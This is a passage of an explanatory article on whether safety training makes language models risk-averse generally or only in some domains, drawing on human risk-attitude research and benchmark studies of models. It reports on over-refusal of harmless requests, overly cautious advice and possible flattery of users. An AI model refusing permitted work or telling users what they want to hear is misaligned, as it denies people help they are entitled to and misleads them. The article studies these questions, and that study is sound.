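# Does safety training make AI models cautious everywhere or only in certain domains?

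## What would it mean for safety training to make a model cautious?

Safety training is any training that developers give a language model, after it has learned to predict text, to stop it from producing harmful outputs or taking harmful actions. Its most familiar result is refusal, as when someone asks a chatbot how to make a weapon and it declines. Suppose the same person then asks whether to move their savings from a bank account into shares. Only their own money is at risk, and the shares will probably earn more over a long period. A model can refuse the first request without favouring the bank account in the second.

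Safety training could still make the model favour the bank account, because training changes numerical weights that the model uses for every answer, whatever the topic, and developers have limited control over how widely the effects spread. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, that teaching a model even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of what it is. They worry, for example, that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation could learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This concern is not a measured result, but Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that tuning models for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more averse to risk in economic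 tasks. Whether the same caution extends to health, friendships and sport depends partly on what the training contains and on what "cautious" means.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. The resulting model can continue a document cautiously or recklessly, because the text contains both kinds of writing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, usually written in the style of a helpful assistant. After that, developers typically train it on comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

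Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons in two steps. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn and to pick one. They trained a second model, the preference model, to predict those picks, then adjusted the assistant by trial and error so that its answers scored higher with the preference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later and simpler method, skips the separate preference model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With either method, the assistant learns from whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the safer answers also tend to be more hesitant or contain more warnings, training can reward hesitation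 along with safety.

Harmlessness tuning is the part of safety training that teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gathered the data for it by red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke the model into behaving badly by seeking help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery, or by drawing out toxic language. The workers then marked the more harmful of the model's two responses. The core dataset had about 42,000 of these comparisons, alongside 44,000 for helpfulness. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) includes a datasheet for a public collection of such attacks. The datasheet's warning to readers covers discriminatory language and discussions of abuse, violence, self-harm and exploitation, but does not mention gambles or investments.

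The boundary of what counts as harmful is less clear than those topics suggest. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide, so a worker who thought a reckless stock tip was harmful could mark it down. Other developers have included advice in the definition. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses an automated rater instructed to check whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive or consequential advice "without modesty or care". Careless advice about someone's savings would fail that last test, which would not apply to a model's choice between two lotteries for itself.

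*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two kinds of assistant, one trained only on helpfulness data and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. If the two differ in how readily they take risks, the harmlessness data are the likely cause. A difference between a raw pretrained model and a finished commercial assistant would be much weaker evidence about the effect of harmlessness data, because those two differ in many other ways.

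### Three things people call caution

Harmlessness tuning trains models to decline to help others do harm. Such refusals can look like extreme risk aversion, but a model with no aversion to risk could sometimes make them too. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might send a given message, and decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to cause harm. Suppose an answer gives each harmless sender 1 unit of benefit, but one sender in a million would use it to do 10 million units of damage. Answering a million people would then produce about 1 million units of benefit and 10 million of damage, so refusing has the higher expected value.

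A model can also be cautious by avoiding risk in its own choices. It might have to pick between a safe option and a risky one in a game with tokens, or, as an agent, between a slow, reliable method and a fast one that may fail. This kind of caution is different from refusing requests, because a model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still take every favourable bet.

Advising users to take less risk is another kind of caution. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) collected dilemmas that people had written about their own lives. One writer was thinking of paying to train for an entirely new career, which might work out well or might waste money and time and affect his wife. A model that tells him to try the change as a small experiment first is giving cautious advice, even though it isn't preventing a crime and has nothing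 of its own at stake.

Developers do not necessarily want more of all three. Bai and colleagues noted in 2022 that too much focus on avoiding harm can produce "safe" responses that do not address what the person needs. Askell and colleagues list poor, overly cautious answers to medical, legal and financial questions among the failures they want Claude to avoid. If a user wants to take up a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, they say Claude may voice concern but should respect the decision. So "safety training" in 2026 can deliberately discourage cautious advice, which the red-teaming data of 2022 did not do.

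It can be easy to miss which of these behaviours an experiment measures. Fish and colleagues framed their lottery questions as requests for advice from someone who had been offered the money. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, told the model that it was playing a choice game. Both studies used lotteries, but only the second asked the model to choose for itself. It therefore matters whether a researcher observes risk-taking in what a model says about itself, what it chooses, or what it advises others to do.

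### Risk aversion and the certainty equivalent

Risk aversion is a narrower term than caution. It means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens. The sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as the gamble is called the certainty equivalent. A chooser whose certainty equivalent is 7.5 tokens will take a sure 8 tokens over this gamble, even though the gamble pays 10 on average. A risk-neutral chooser has a certainty equivalent of 10, and a risk-seeking chooser has one above 10.

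Mikaelson and colleagues tested a series of OpenAI models on this gamble, offering sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens and repeating each offer 50 times. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57 and the much newer GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. A neutral score is about 9.5, because the offers rise in whole tokens and a neutral chooser switches somewhere between 9 and 10.

Economists usually explain a certainty equivalent below the expected value with a utility function, a curve showing how much each amount is worth to the chooser. If the curve is a straight line, the twentieth token is worth as much as the first, and the chooser is risk-neutral. If it is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, each additional token adds less. For example, if the utility of x tokens is x^0.71, twenty tokens have a utility of about 8.4, and a 50% chance of getting them has a utility of about 4.2. A sure 7.5 tokens also has a utility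 of about 4.2, so the certainty equivalent is about 7.5. If utility were the square root of x, which curves more sharply, the certainty equivalent would be 5.

The research organisation Forethought uses the same idea in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which defines risk aversion as diminishing marginal utility of resources. Its example is an AI that takes a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The chooser with the 0.71 curve would also take the $40, because it values that gamble only as much as a certain payment of about $38.

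The curve describes choices but does not explain them. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that someone who takes the small sure sum may dislike uncertainty or may have little use for a large amount, and that their test cannot separate the two explanations. Writing about people, Blais and Weber (2006) note in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* that "risk attitude" in expected-utility theory is only a label for the shape of the curve, though people often use the term to mean a personality trait. Concluding from a low certainty equivalent that a model is cautious also treats the shape of the curve as a trait.

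A model's certainty equivalent can also depend on whose tokens are at stake. When Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with an expected value of 10 tokens, Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when it played for itself and 7.76 when it played for a human. GLM-5.2 dropped from 9.50 to 8.34, while GPT-5.6 Sol was at 9.50 in both cases. A researcher who had tested Kimi K3 only on its own tokens would have called it risk-neutral and missed that it was more cautious when playing for a human.

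### Five domains and their distance from the training data

Tokens cover only a small part of what people mean by risk. Blais and Weber's questionnaire, DOSPERT, covers five domains of life, because people who take risks in one often avoid them in another. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 things, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Comparing these items with the contents of harmlessness data gives a rough idea of how far safety training would have to generalize to affect each domain. The ordering below is a judgement based on topics, and nobody has measured how far the training would have to generalize.

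Ethical risks are the closest to what safety training covers. The items include having an affair with a married person and passing off somebody else's work as one's own. Red-teaming prompts are largely requests to take part in wrongdoing, so a model trained on them has had a lot of practice rejecting it. Health and safety risks, such as unprotected sex, are also close, because self-harm is among the red-teaming topics and medical questions are an obvious case where advice can have serious consequences.

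Financial risks are far from what safety training covers. Investing 10% of one's annual income in a new business venture is legal and sometimes wise, unlike robbing a bank. The rating instructions about consequential advice are somewhat relevant to financial advice, but they have little bearing on a model's own choices between gambles. Recreational risks, such as a weekend sky-diving class, are also far from what the training covers. But sky-diving can cause serious injury, so a model that had learned a broad lesson about bodily danger might become cautious about sky-diving well before it became cautious about shares.

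Safety training could make a model either more or less willing to take social risks, such as disagreeing with an authority figure on a major issue, which is the sample item. Harmlessness data penalise offensive speech, which might teach a model to avoid speaking out. Training for honesty can have the opposite effect. Both pressures appear in one document, where Askell and colleagues write that honesty sometimes requires courage and that giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy violates it. Yet they also want Claude, by default, to keep its own opinions on contested political topics like abortion to itself. A high social score is weak evidence of boldness, because a model that readily contradicts an authority may be taking a social risk or just reporting what it believes to be true.

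### Three hypotheses

There are three main ways in which harmlessness tuning could make a model look more cautious:

1. A general caution trait. Training creates or strengthens one disposition that lowers the model's risk-taking in every domain.
2. A domain-bound shift. Training lowers risk-taking only in domains that resemble the training data.
3. A surface habit. Training teaches a pattern of answering, such as picking the low number or declining, that looks like caution although the model weighs no risk.

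For a model that answers DOSPERT before and after harmlessness tuning, they predict the following.

| Domain | General caution trait | Domain-bound shift | Surface habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Less risk-taking | Clearly less risk-taking | Lower ratings, some refusals |
| Health and safety | Less risk-taking | Clearly less risk-taking | Lower ratings, some refusals |
| Social | Less risk-taking, including less open disagreement | Unclear, could go either way | Lower ratings |
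| Financial | Less risk-taking | Little or no change | Lower ratings |
| Recreational | Less risk-taking | Little or no change | Lower ratings |

If safety training makes a model cautious in general, its willingness to take risks should fall in every domain, though not necessarily by the same amount. The caution should also appear outside the questionnaire, as lower certainty equivalents and more careful advice. Falls in ethics and health can't distinguish general caution from a domain-specific shift, because both hypotheses predict them. The test therefore depends mostly on money and recreation, which harmlessness data barely cover.

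A surface habit is harder to rule out because it can produce scores similar to those from a general trait or a domain-bound shift. A model that has learned to pick low numbers will score as cautious in all five domains, just as a model with a general trait would. A model that has learned to decline whatever sounds dangerous will show most of its apparent caution in ethics and health, like a model with a domain-bound shift. This second habit is a form of over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Researchers can expose a low-number habit by reversing the scale so that 7 is the cautious answer. A model that weighs risk will then choose high numbers, while a model with the habit will keep choosing low ones and appear reckless. Researchers can also change the odds, since even a very risk-averse chooser will accept a gamble that is good enough.

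An early result shows why such checks are necessary. In the 2024 version of *AI as Decision-Maker*, an untuned model's investments varied widely and averaged $6.98. After tuning for harmlessness, the model invested exactly $5 every time. A lower average is what we would expect if tuning had made the model cautious in general, but a model that invests the same round amount on every trial may not be weighing the risk at all.

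## Is willingness to take risks one trait or several in people?

Research supports a general trait of caution in people, though it is weaker than the everyday idea of a "risk-taker" suggests. By the early 2000s many psychologists thought there was no such trait, because one person could be reckless with money and careful on a ski slope. Later studies that used more measures found evidence for it.

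Some early questionnaires were built on the assumption that willingness to take risks is a single trait. In the Choice Dilemma Questionnaire, which Kogan and Wallach published in 1964, respondents read about twelve people facing hard decisions. One is an accountant with severe heart trouble who could have an operation that might cure him or kill him. Respondents tick the lowest chance of success at which the operation would be worth having, and their answers to all twelve dilemmas are added into one score. That score is meaningful only if people who would gamble on surgery also tend to gamble in the other eleven situations.

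### How researchers built the DOSPERT scale

Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, aimed to replace the single score with a separate one for each of five domains of life. They gave 560 students at Ohio State University 101 short descriptions of risky behaviour, such as co-signing a friend's car loan or trying bungee jumping. The students rated, on five-point scales, how likely they were to do each one and how risky it seemed. For each domain, the researchers kept the ten items that correlated most strongly with the domain's total score.

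They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items on which people's answers rise and fall together. Five groups were hard to interpret because some items belonged to several at once. Six groups made more sense, with financial risk split into gambling, where the odds are out of your control, and investing, which seems more manageable. The students' answers also grouped some items differently than the researchers intended. Buying illegal drugs and driving after three drinks, both written as ethical items, grouped with health risks such as binge drinking and smoking.

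A later round with 357 students produced a 40-item version. Blais and Weber cut it to 30 items in 2006 and reworded those that suited only American undergraduates, so that "plagiarizing a term paper" became "passing off somebody else's work as your own". Some domains still cover less than their names suggest. *DOSPERT+M*, an extension of the scale to medical decisions, notes that the health and safety items cover only preventive behaviour. They include seat belts and helmets, but nothing like the accountant's operation.

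### How far the domains go together

If risk-taking were one trait, people who scored high in one domain would tend to score high in the others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two scores are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. These are the correlations that Weber and colleagues found between domains:

| Pair of domains | First study (560 students) | Third study (357 students) |
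|---|---|---|
| Health and ethical | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Financial and ethical | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Financial and recreational | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Health and recreational | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ethical and recreational | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Financial and health | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Recreational and social | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Health and social | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ethical and social | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Financial and social | 0.36 | −0.07 |

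In the first study every correlation was positive and the average was 0.44, so students who took one kind of risk tended to take the others. In the third study most of the correlations were lower, and social risk barely correlated with the rest. The researchers had changed some of the items and the labels on the rating scale between the two studies, so the results may depend quite heavily on the details of the questionnaire.

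Financial risk-taking also split into gambling and investing, which correlated at only 0.33 in the third study. Students who were more willing to gamble were also more willing to take risks with their health (0.44), but willingness to invest was almost unrelated to willingness to take health risks (0.04).

Weber and colleagues also classified 116 of the students in each domain, as risk-seeking if they scored more than one standard deviation above the average and risk-averse if they scored more than one below. None was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four were risk-seeking in all five. They concluded that a person's risk attitudes are not consistent across domains.

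This conclusion seems too strong to draw only from the number of students with extreme scores in all five domains. Only about 15% of students passed each cut-off in any one domain, so extreme scores in all five would be rare even if a general trait existed. A more informative figure from the same table is that only two students were risk-seeking in one domain and risk-averse in another, when about 33 would have been if the domains were unrelated. Most students leaned one way or stayed near the middle, although the researchers had picked them to cover the full range of total scores, which may have exaggerated their consistency.

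Blais and Weber measured this inconsistency in 359 English- and French-speaking adults in North America. Of the variation in risk-taking scores, 87% was between the five domains within the same person, and only 13% was between people. But the 87% includes differences between domains that nearly everyone shares. Most people are more willing to disagree with an authority figure than to keep a stranger's wallet, and on a scale from 6 to 42 the average score was 32.6 for social risks and 16.9 for ethical ones. These shared differences aren't evidence about whether some people are bolder than others in general. Going by the averages that Blais and Weber report, they account for about half of the variation within people. Without them, differences between people would make up about a third of the remaining variation.

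### Perceived risk and attitude to risk

Two people can behave differently because they disagree about how risky something is, or because they agree about the risk and one of them minds it less. Weber and colleagues separated these possibilities with a simple equation:

likelihood of doing it = c + a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk

In the equation, a is how strongly an expected benefit attracts someone, b is how strongly a perceived risk puts them off, and c is a baseline. The researchers call b the person's perceived-risk attitude. The students rated every activity for likelihood, benefit and risk, and the researchers then fitted the equation separately for each student in each domain.

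For recreational risks, the average values were c = 2.31, a = 0.38 and b = −0.16. Suppose two students with these values are thinking about a bungee jump. The first expects a great benefit (5 out of 5) and sees little risk (2), which gives a likelihood of 2.31 + 1.90 − 0.32 = 3.89 out of 5. The second expects no benefit (1) and sees extreme risk (5), which gives 2.31 + 0.38 − 0.80 = 1.89. Both respond to a given amount of perceived risk in the same way, but if we only asked how likely they were to jump, we would call the first a risk-taker and the second cautious.

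The students' answers partly fit this picture. In 99 of the 116 cases, perceived risk put the student off in some or all domains and left them indifferent in any others. Another 14 students were indifferent in every domain, and almost nobody was attracted by risk itself. The same explanation fit the difference between men and women. Women reported less risk-taking in every domain except the social one, but they also saw more risk and less benefit in the activities, and their values of a and b did not differ significantly from men's. Weber and colleagues cite similar findings about entrepreneurs, who seem to differ from other managers because they are too optimistic about the risks, not because they like risk more.

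The way to change risky behaviour depends on its cause. If a skier takes dangerous runs because he underestimates the danger, accident statistics might make him ski more carefully without changing how he invests. If he knows the danger and doesn't mind it, the statistics won't help, and something that made him mind risk more might also affect his investments. Safety training could likewise make a language model rate particular activities as more dangerous or give more weight to danger of any kind, and only the second change would be a general caution trait.

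However, people may not have a single attitude to perceived risk. The students' attitudes agreed in direction across domains, but how strongly a student disliked perceived risk in one domain did not predict how strongly they disliked it in another. Some of this could be noise, since each estimate came from only ten items. But Weber and colleagues suggest that attitude to perceived risk may not be a very informative trait, because most people mildly dislike perceived risk and differ more in what they perceive.

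The students may also not have judged risk and benefit separately. Riskier activities usually offer larger rewards, but the students rated the more beneficial activities as less risky (the average correlation was −0.46). They may have based both ratings on an overall feeling about each activity. Someone might call jumping off a bridge safe because they already want to do it, in which case the equation reverses cause and effect. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot settle this with their data.

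Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke (2006), in *Domain Specificity in Experimental Measures and Participant Recruitment*, instead recruited people known for taking one kind of risk. They found that people who take a lot of risk in one area, such as bungee jumping, can take a moderate amount in others, such as finance. Perceived benefit explained more of the risk-taking than perceived risk did. This fits the example above, where the difference in expected benefit accounts for about three quarters of the gap between the two students.

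The bungee jumpers' moderate scores in other domains don't rule out a general trait. If recreational and financial risk-taking correlate at 0.4, a group two standard deviations above average in recreation should be only about 0.8 standard deviations above average in finance. The jumpers' scores are evidence against a trait strong enough to determine everything a person does, but few people would defend that view.

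### Real choices about insurance and pensions

The evidence so far rests largely on what people say they would do. *How General Are Risk Preferences* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied what 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa did with their own money. Alcoa introduced new benefits in 2004, so employees had to make fresh choices about most of them. The paper examined their choices in five kinds of insurance (health, prescription drugs, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability) and how much of their pension contributions they put into nearly risk-free funds.

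Each set of options ranged from more to less financial risk. For example, the riskiest family health plan made employees pay the first $3,000 of their medical costs each year, while the safest covered those costs from the start. The researchers could therefore test whether people who took more risk than their colleagues in one decision also did so in the others.

Employees' insurance and pension choices were weakly correlated, with an average correlation between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the method. Correlations were higher between similar decisions, at 0.59 for the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 for health and drug insurance. The pension choice correlated with the insurance choices at only about 0.03 to 0.06. Employees who were ill might want more of every kind of health cover, which would look like caution. But when Einav and colleagues adjusted for predicted and actual claims,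 most of the correlations between insurance choices fell only slightly.

These correlations matter more than their size suggests. An employee's other insurance choices predicted a given insurance choice about four times better than detailed demographic data did. Inattention may also hide some consistency. Health insurance and pension choices were slightly more correlated among people who adjusted their pension investments during the year (0.08) than among those who did not (0.05). Einav and colleagues estimate that a single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for about 30% of employees. That estimate uses a lenient standard for a general trait, because it allows the overall level of caution to differ between decisions as long as people keep the same rank relative to their colleagues.

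All six decisions were about money, yet people's caution about insurance only weakly predicted their caution in investing their pensions. One financial test therefore can't represent the whole financial domain. Einav and colleagues also warn that the consistency they found might not persist across more varied parts of life.

### The bifactor model

The evidence for both views is a pattern of correlations that are mostly positive but modest. The bifactor model describes this pattern by splitting each score into a general part, which affects all of a person's scores, and a domain part, which affects only one area. Suppose, for instance, that

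score = 0.6 × general part + 0.6 × domain part + remainder

where the remainder includes measurement error, and the scores and both parts are in standard deviations from the average. Two invented people, Anna and Ben, might then look like this if we ignore the remainder:

| | General part | Recreational part | Financial part | Recreational score | Financial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +1.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
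| Ben | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Anna is an enthusiastic skydiver but a slightly cautious investor, so her risk-taking is partly domain-specific. She also takes more risk than Ben in both domains because her general willingness to take risks is higher.

The model also explains why researchers who agree on the data can disagree on the conclusion, since a general trait can be a poor guide to any single decision and still be easy to detect in a long questionnaire. In this example, the general part accounts for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the variance (how much people differ) in each score, the domain part for another 36%, and the remainder for 28%. Scores in two domains then correlate at 0.36, which is close to many of the figures for DOSPERT. We could predict very little about how someone handles their finances from how they behave on a ski slope, because a correlation of 0.36 explains only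 13% of the variance. But if we average a person's scores over five domains, the domain parts and remainders partly cancel out, and the general part makes up about 74% of the variance in that average.

Highhouse, Nye and colleagues (2016), in *Structure of the Dospert*, applied a bifactor analysis to 921 people's answers to DOSPERT, a scale built to measure risk-taking separately in each domain. They found domain-specific factors, but also evidence of a general disposition to take risks, which seemed useful for real-world prediction.

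### A general factor across 39 measures

A factor found in one questionnaire could come from how people fill it in. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, reduced this problem by giving 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a day-long session. Twenty-two were self-descriptions, including DOSPERT. Eight measured how often people did risky things, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, including choices between lotteries and a game in which players pump up a balloon that may burst. Most of the tasks paid real money.

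The researchers found a general factor, which they call R, and seven narrower ones, most of which matched an area of life, such as health, investment, recreation, traffic or work. The whole model explained 31% of the variance in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that. So R explained about 19% of all the variance, the narrower factors explained about 12%, and the remaining 69% was unexplained. When Mata, Frey and colleagues write that a general factor accounts for over 50% of the "systematic" variance, they mean over half of the variance the model explains. For comparison, Frey and colleagues cite similar models that explain 50% of the variance in intelligence measures and 62% in measures of mental disorders.

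R was very stable. When 109 of the participants repeated the session six months later, their two sets of R scores correlated at 0.85. The same correlation averaged 0.68 for individual self-descriptions and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Participants who reported more willingness to take risks than others did in the first session usually did so again in the second.

R reflects people's own accounts of their risk-taking, and it explained little or nothing of what they did in the behavioural tasks. The average correlation between self-descriptions and tasks was 0.06, and the average correlation among the tasks themselves was only 0.08. Ranking people by their results across all the tasks gave almost the same spread as ranking them at random. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures that fitted the model best, it explained 53% of the variance, but none of those measures was a behavioural task.

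Unreliable tasks explain part of the gap, but correcting for measurement error did not close it. Frey and colleagues suggest that each task makes its own demands, such as learning from experience or doing arithmetic, and that people form a preference on the spot from the way a task presents the choice. The sums of money may also have been too small to matter to participants. A smaller study by Weber and colleagues had found closer agreement. Students with higher financial scores on the questionnaire took more risks in a card game for real money (a correlation of 0.28). That correlation is still too weak to treat a questionnaire and a gamble as interchangeable in people, and nobody should assume they are interchangeable in language models without checking.

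If the tasks don't measure R, R may be just a habit of describing oneself as bold rather than a trait. The wish to look good certainly affects some answers. Weber and colleagues found that students who scored higher on a test of impression management reported taking fewer ethical risks (a correlation of −0.51) and fewer health risks (−0.34). But R also explained a substantial part of the differences in several measures of actual habits, such as smoking, although these were also self-reported. Frey and colleagues also cite research on impulsivity in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, while the figure for behavioural tasks was only about 0.1. Self-descriptions are therefore unlikely to be nothing but bias, though this evidence comes from a related trait.

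The evidence for a general factor in self-descriptions is now fairly strong, but how many domains there are and which test measures them best remain open. Zhang, Highhouse and Nye created a short questionnaire that asks only about risk-taking in general, described in *Development and validation of the General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)*. In five studies with 1,523 participants, adding it to personality tests and DOSPERT improved predictions of outcomes at work, in education and in life. Tynan (2018) found that DOSPERT fits six domains better than five and does not agree well with other measures, in *The Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Scale lacks convergence with alternative risk-taking propensity measures*.

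### Why a factor does not predict the effect of training

A general factor describes how people differ from each other, so it does not show that changing someone's behaviour in one domain would change it in the others. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, but doing only press-ups is unlikely to strengthen someone's legs. Even for intelligence, as Frey and colleagues note, researchers still disagree about why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others.

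In the bifactor example, suppose a safety course lowers Anna's recreational score by 0.6. The course could lower her general part by 1, in which case her financial score would also fall by 0.6. Or it could lower only her recreational part by 1, and her financial score would not change. The correlation between the two domains before the course is 0.36 in either case, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

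Correlations can also miss a very broad effect. If a course made everyone more cautious by the same amount in every domain, average risk-taking would fall, but the correlations would stay the same because the differences between people wouldn't change. A researcher who compared only the factors before and after the course would conclude that it had no effect.

To find out whether training in one domain changes risk-taking in others, researchers would have to randomly assign people to training about one domain, such as road safety, and measure their risk-taking in all five domains before and after. Ratings of perceived risk and benefit would help show whether the training had changed what people saw as dangerous or how much they minded danger. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment. The DOSPERT studies collected ratings without trying to change them, Einav and colleagues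 observed choices that employees made anyway, and Frey and colleagues repeated their measures after six months without intervening. The stability of R is therefore evidence that people rarely change rank without intervention, but not evidence about whether training could change their rank.

Harmlessness tuning is an intervention of this kind, so factor studies of people are only indirect evidence about it, and a factor study of models would be too. Suppose someone gave DOSPERT to a hundred language models and found that those most careful about health were also the most careful about money. This might be because tuning on harmful requests makes models cautious about everything. But it might also be because developers who worry about medical advice tend to worry about financial advice too, and train their models separately on each.

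## Can risk tests written for people measure a model's caution?

Risk tests written for people can partly measure a model's caution. Researchers have given DOSPERT to dozens of language models, and a model's score helps predict how risky its advice will be when someone describes a personal dilemma, but not how it handles a gamble with stated odds. If safety training lowered a model's DOSPERT score, we would have some reason to expect more cautious advice from it, but little reason to expect smaller bets.

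Consistent scores alone don't show that a test works. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that several models each scored about the same across five runs of a 50-item version of DOSPERT, and concludes that they have a relatively stable risk trait. But a model that answered 3 to every question would also get the same score each time. To find out what the score measures, researchers have to compare it with something else the model does.

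### Eight tests for models and people

Fish and colleagues made this comparison with 54 models that six developers released between January 2025 and July 2026. Each model took eight tests. Two were questionnaires, DOSPERT and a longer survey with 53 questions about risk. Another two were sets of lotteries, one with a $10 prize and the other with prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion. In each lottery, the model chose between a chance of the prize and a sure amount, and the researchers raised the sure amount in steps to find when the model switched to taking it.

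The other four tests used two collections of dilemmas. The researchers took 26 dilemmas from logs of real chatbot conversations, and 254 people wrote another 508 about their own lives. For each collection, one test had the models write replies, and the other had them rate pairs of replies written by other models. To score the written replies, a separate model compared them two at a time and picked the one with riskier advice. A statistical method then turned these choices into a score, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. In the rating tests, one reply in each pair came from Grok 4.20, which gives relatively risky advice, and the other from GPT-5.6 Terra, which is relatively cautious. A model's score, from −2 to +2, shows how strongly it preferred Grok's replies.

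A lottery score means little if the model can't do the arithmetic or changes its answer when asked again. Fish and colleagues therefore kept only the 29 of 54 models that correctly answered at least 95% of a set of basic questions about risky choices and were consistent across repetitions. They also recruited 840 people and kept the 547 who passed attention and comprehension checks and did not appear to be using AI. All 547 took DOSPERT and the $10 lotteries, which paid real money to one in ten participants. Then 254 rated replies to their own dilemmas, and the other 293 wrote replies to other people's.

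The models were somewhat more cautious than the people and much more alike. They averaged 2.67 on DOSPERT's seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.31, while people averaged 3.03 with a standard deviation of 0.72. All 29 models preferred the cautious replies on average, and more strongly than the average person did. Safety training might have caused this, but we can't tell from this comparison because the models differ from people in so many other ways.

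### How well DOSPERT predicts advice

Fish and colleagues used regressions to predict how much a person or a model would prefer Grok's riskier replies. The table gives the slopes, with standard errors in brackets. R² is the share of the variation that each regression explains.

| Predictors | People (254) | Models (29) |
|---|---|---|
| DOSPERT alone | 0.168 (0.085), R² = 0.017 | 0.527 (0.165), R² = 0.278 |
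| $10 lotteries alone | −0.199 (0.368), R² = 0.001 | −4.166 (3.490), R² = 0.047 |
| Both together: DOSPERT | 0.181 (0.084) | 0.510 (0.181) |
| Both together: $10 lotteries | −0.339 (0.366) | −0.980 (2.691) |
| Both together: R² | 0.021 | 0.280 |

A model that scores one point higher on DOSPERT prefers the riskier replies by about half a point more. The lotteries don't reliably predict this preference, either alone or alongside DOSPERT, even when the prizes are large. The same pattern holds for people, but the link between DOSPERT and preferred advice is weaker, which is why Fish and colleagues say that the questionnaire has "amplified" predictive power in models. Part of the difference in R² comes from the amount of data. Each model's rating is averaged over 508 dilemmas and each person's over only two, so random variation weakens the measured link more in people.

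Models' DOSPERT scores also predicted how risky their written advice was, although people's scores did not predict how risky their advice was. The effect is small in practice. In a regression on 44,196 replies, a model that scored one point higher on DOSPERT was 5.1 percentage points more likely to recommend the riskier option. The 29 models scored between 2.06 and 3.34, so the highest-scoring model would recommend the riskier option about 50% of the time and the lowest-scoring about 43.5%.

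These results held up under most of the checks that Fish and colleagues ran. Two other judge models ranked the 29 models almost identically (rank correlations of at least 0.96). When the researchers scored only which option a reply recommended and ignored its tone, the ranking changed little (0.89 for people's dilemmas and 0.91 for those from chat logs). Rewording the prompts also made little difference. DOSPERT predicted written advice more strongly when models did more reasoning before answering, and at the lowest reasoning setting it no longer predicted the advice reliably.

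Two of the checks are less reassuring. The judge's verdict exactly matched that of the people who wrote the dilemmas only 66% of the time, compared with 39% expected by chance. The researchers also tested whether bolder users got riskier advice, which would suggest that models were telling users what they wanted to hear. They found no reliable effect. But the estimated effect of the user's score (3.2 percentage points per point) wasn't much smaller than that of the model's own score, and people's scores vary more than twice as much as models' scores, so the test could have missed some flattery.

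A bigger problem is that the 29 models are not independent. Models from one developer share much of their training, and the seven Claude models score high on both DOSPERT and the dilemmas. When the results are recalculated without the Claude models, using the scores Fish and colleagues publish for each model, the slope for preferred advice falls from 0.53 to about 0.15 and the correlation falls from 0.53 to 0.21. The correlation between DOSPERT and written advice falls from 0.39 to 0.21. With only 22 models left, a correlation of 0.21 could easily be due to chance. So most of the evidence that DOSPERT predicts advice comes from the difference between Claude and the other models.

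Fish and colleagues also tried to predict the behaviour of seven models released after they had collected their main data. Two failed the consistency or competence checks. The other five (two from OpenAI, two Claude models and one Gemini) fell loosely along the line the researchers had fitted to the original 29. The test is useful because the line was fixed in advance, but with only two Claude models among the five, it can't show whether DOSPERT distinguishes models from the same developer.

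### Asking a model about skydiving

Risk tests written for people include questions about taking a skydiving class, having an affair and going without a seat belt. A language model can't do any of these things, so it seems reasonable to object that its answers are fiction and that an average of thirty such answers doesn't measure its caution.

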